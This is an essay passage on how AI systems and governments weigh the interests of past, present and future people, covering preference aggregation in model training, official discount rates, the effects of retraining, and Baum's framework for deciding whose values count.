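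Choices between pairs of options don't show how strongly people prefer one to the other. If annotators split evenly between two responses, they might all be nearly indifferent, or each half might strongly prefer its choice. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to tell these cases apart. But this method requires people who can answer a second question, which excludes past and future people.

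### Official discount rates

Governments have to compare generations anyway, and they usually assume that the same consumption gives everyone the same utility. The British government's Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, builds its discount rate *r* on this assumption:

r = δ + L + μg

According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent review led by the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, the government uses these values:

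| Term | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| δ | Discount for delay alone | 0.5% |
| L | Allowance for catastrophic risk | 1% |
| μ | How quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer | 1 |
| g | Expected yearly growth in consumption per person | 2% |

These give a rate of 3.5%. With μ equal to 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. At 2% growth, consumption per person doubles in about 35 years. The assumption that later people will be richer contributes 2 percentage points, more than half the rate. Sidgwick and Ramsey would object only to δ. For very long-term projects, the government also tests what happens if δ is zero.

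HM Treasury's discount rate falls for more distant years, from 3.5% for the first 30 years to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Officials who restart this schedule at each appraisal can reverse their own decisions. Suppose a public forest will yield timber worth £100 million if the government fells it in 2066, or £190 million if it waits until 2086.

| Date of appraisal | Value of felling in 2066 | Value of waiting until 2086 | Better option |
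| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | £26.5 million | £27.9 million | Wait |
| 2066 | £100 million | £95.5 million | Fell |

In a 2026 appraisal, the twenty years between the two dates are years 41 to 60, so officials discount them at 3.0%. In a 2066 appraisal, they are the first twenty years, so the rate is 3.5%. If officials repeated the appraisal every year, they would change their minds in 2047 without learning anything new about the forest.

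Whether this is a mistake depends on why the rate declines. HM Treasury's technical annexes to the review discuss declining rates in a chapter on uncertainty. If the rate declines because growth is uncertain, officials in 2066 will know how much richer people have become, and should use that evidence to draw up a new schedule instead of restarting the old one. But if the rate declines because it averages the views of people with different discount factors, as Owen and Ruth's did, the passage of time alone is not a reason to restart it. Officials would have to argue that the people alive in 2066 are entitled to decide afresh.

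The government could prevent the reversal by applying the 3.0% rate to the calendar years 2057 to 2101 rather than to years 31 to 75 of every appraisal. It would then have to justify counting from 2026 rather than from some other year.

In the United States, the weight that regulators give to future benefits has changed with the government. Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version used discount rates of 3% and 7%. A revision in November 2023 replaced them with a default of 2%, and lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025, Executive Order 14192 directed the Office of Management and Budget to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. That version lets agencies add a calculation at a lower positive rate if a regulation has important effects on later generations, but 3% and 7% remain the standard rates. A benefit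 of $100 in a century is worth about $13.80 today at 2%, $5.20 at 3% and 12 cents at 7%, so a regulation that passed a cost-benefit test in 2024 could fail it in 2025 with the same predicted effects.

### When an AI model's clock starts

An official appraisal has a date on the cover, but it is less clear what counts as year zero for an AI agent whose developer keeps retraining or replacing the underlying model. Year zero could be when the developer collects the human judgments, when it releases the model, or when the town first uses it.

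Suppose the agent treats the original weights as binding, and the developer replaces the model every two years. If the new model doesn't receive the number the agent stores for each stakeholder, it starts again with equal weights for Owen and Ruth. The agent then alternates between a festival and a year of building, which is worth 2.09 to the first decision-maker, compared with 3.20 if the weights had carried over. The developer's release schedule would then determine how long the town's commitments last. The town could avoid this by keeping the numbers in its own records and giving them to each new model.

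Retraining also affects how long earlier people's judgments last. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point during training. Halpern and colleagues give the result for an idealised case, where training reaches the best possible trade-off:

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(β × score)

Here, the score comes from annotators' judgments, and a larger β allows the model to move further from its starting point. Suppose β is 1. Annotators in 2026 score advice to spend the endowment one point higher than advice to save it, and annotators in 2028 score it one point lower. If the developer starts the 2028 training from the 2026 model, the two scores cancel, and the odds of the model advising spending return to their original level. The 2026 judgments count as much as the 2028 ones and would never fade. If the developer starts again from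 the original model, the 2026 judgments count for nothing, and the odds fall to 37% of their original level. Developers may choose between these methods for engineering reasons, but the choice also helps set how fast past judgments fade, which is the role of η in historical discounting.

### Whose judgments shape a model

In a model by Wojtowicz and colleagues, training an AI system on annotators' pooled comparisons has the same average effect on people's welfare as answering each question by picking an annotator at random and following that person's choice. This holds if the system is asked the same mix of questions in use as in training. Whoever recruits the annotators therefore sets the welfare weights, and people outside the pool have a weight of zero.

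The dead and the unborn can never be annotators, because an annotator has to read two new responses and choose one. A model might learn from the founder's letters before this stage, so they could affect its starting probabilities. But learning to predict her sentences is different from giving weight to what she wanted. Later residents can influence the result only through annotators who care about them, as Ruth does.

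Their absence can change what the model recommends. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every response, the usual training method ranks responses by Borda score, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative. Suppose residents ask how to use a windfall, and annotators compare advice to spend it, split it or save it. Sixty per cent rank these "spend, split, save" and the rest rank them "split, save, spend". The last column adds, for every annotator, two later residents who would rank them "save, split, spend".

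| Advice | Score from annotators alone | Score with later residents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spend | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Split | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Save | 0.20 | 0.73 |

The annotators' result is a compromise, although most of them would rather spend. Including later residents moves saving from last place to first.

Real training can also violate the Pareto principle. A practical scoring function computes every score from the same parameters, so fitting one comparison better can mean fitting another worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a scoring function whose scores are weighted sums of a response's features can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second.

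The survey and the paper on algorithmic impact cover topics including near-duplicate responses, strategic lying and protection for people whom the majority would harm. But both aggregate the preferences of a given population at a single time. Neither gives people discount factors or discusses how to weigh that population against people who are dead or not yet born, so the work on human feedback barely overlaps with Pitis's.

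Some of the methods used for language models might also work for the endowment. Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed the preferences of 2,387 people about language model responses. Standard training left some of them worse off than if the model had chosen at random. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for each person and giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. The endowment's designer could set a similar minimum for the residents of 2060, but would first have to estimate what they will want.

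### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish documents on how their models should behave, which can protect people who take no part in training or in a conversation. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec includes the goal of preventing serious harm to users or others. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude distinguishes people whose instructions the model should follow from people whose interests it should consider, such as third parties. Both documents restrict help with catastrophic weapons, which protects later generations as well as living people. Neither sets a discount rate or a rate for trading the interests of today's users against those of people born later.

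Rules against serious harm may do little to prevent harm that builds up slowly. Baum discusses self-driving cars, whose energy use per mile varied by 13% in one study depending on how they were programmed. A car that learns from its passengers may drive fast and use more energy. No single trip seriously harms anyone in 2100, but a worldwide fleet could. The car would therefore need to give some weight to later people on every trip, as well as follow a list of things it must never do.

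### Deciding who counts

Baum divides the design of such systems into three decisions: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because its answer would depend on whose values it consulted and how. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in many countries depended on a vote by men.

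Future people raise difficulties at all three stages. Baum argues that unless they have standing from the outset, the system will probably give their interests little consideration, because living people tend to value the future less than the present. Their interests can't be measured directly, so the designer must choose living people as proxies. If each future person counts equally, they could outweigh everyone alive today by number alone.

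The 2020 paper concentrates on living and future people. A later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024), mentions past generations as a group that designers might exclude, and warns that people could manipulate who gets counted. If an AI system follows the values of everyone alive, someone could change its goals by killing those who disagree. Less violent methods include fertility policies that favour one group, or mass-producing AI systems whose own values count.

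Past killings already affect which values an AI system would count. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on future generations and on nonhumans than other populations. Without the genocides they suffered, there would be more people with these values for an AI system to count.

Baum also observes that if only living adults have standing, killing people doesn't break the rule about who counts, because the victims no longer have standing. Any objection to the killing has to come from the law or another ethical theory. This suggests a reason to count the dead that doesn't depend on whether they have interests. Suppose 55 residents oppose a plan and 45 support it, and the supporters kill 20 opponents. An agent that counts only the living would then find a 45 to 35 majority in favour. If it still counts the victims' views, the plan loses by 55 to 45, as it would have without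 the killings.

This protection weakens if the agent gives the wishes of the dead less weight over time. If it multiplied their weight by 0.97 each year, the 20 victims would count as fewer than 10 people after 23 years, and the agent would favor the plan. The agent could make an exception for people killed because of their views, but it would need to know what they had wanted and why they had died.
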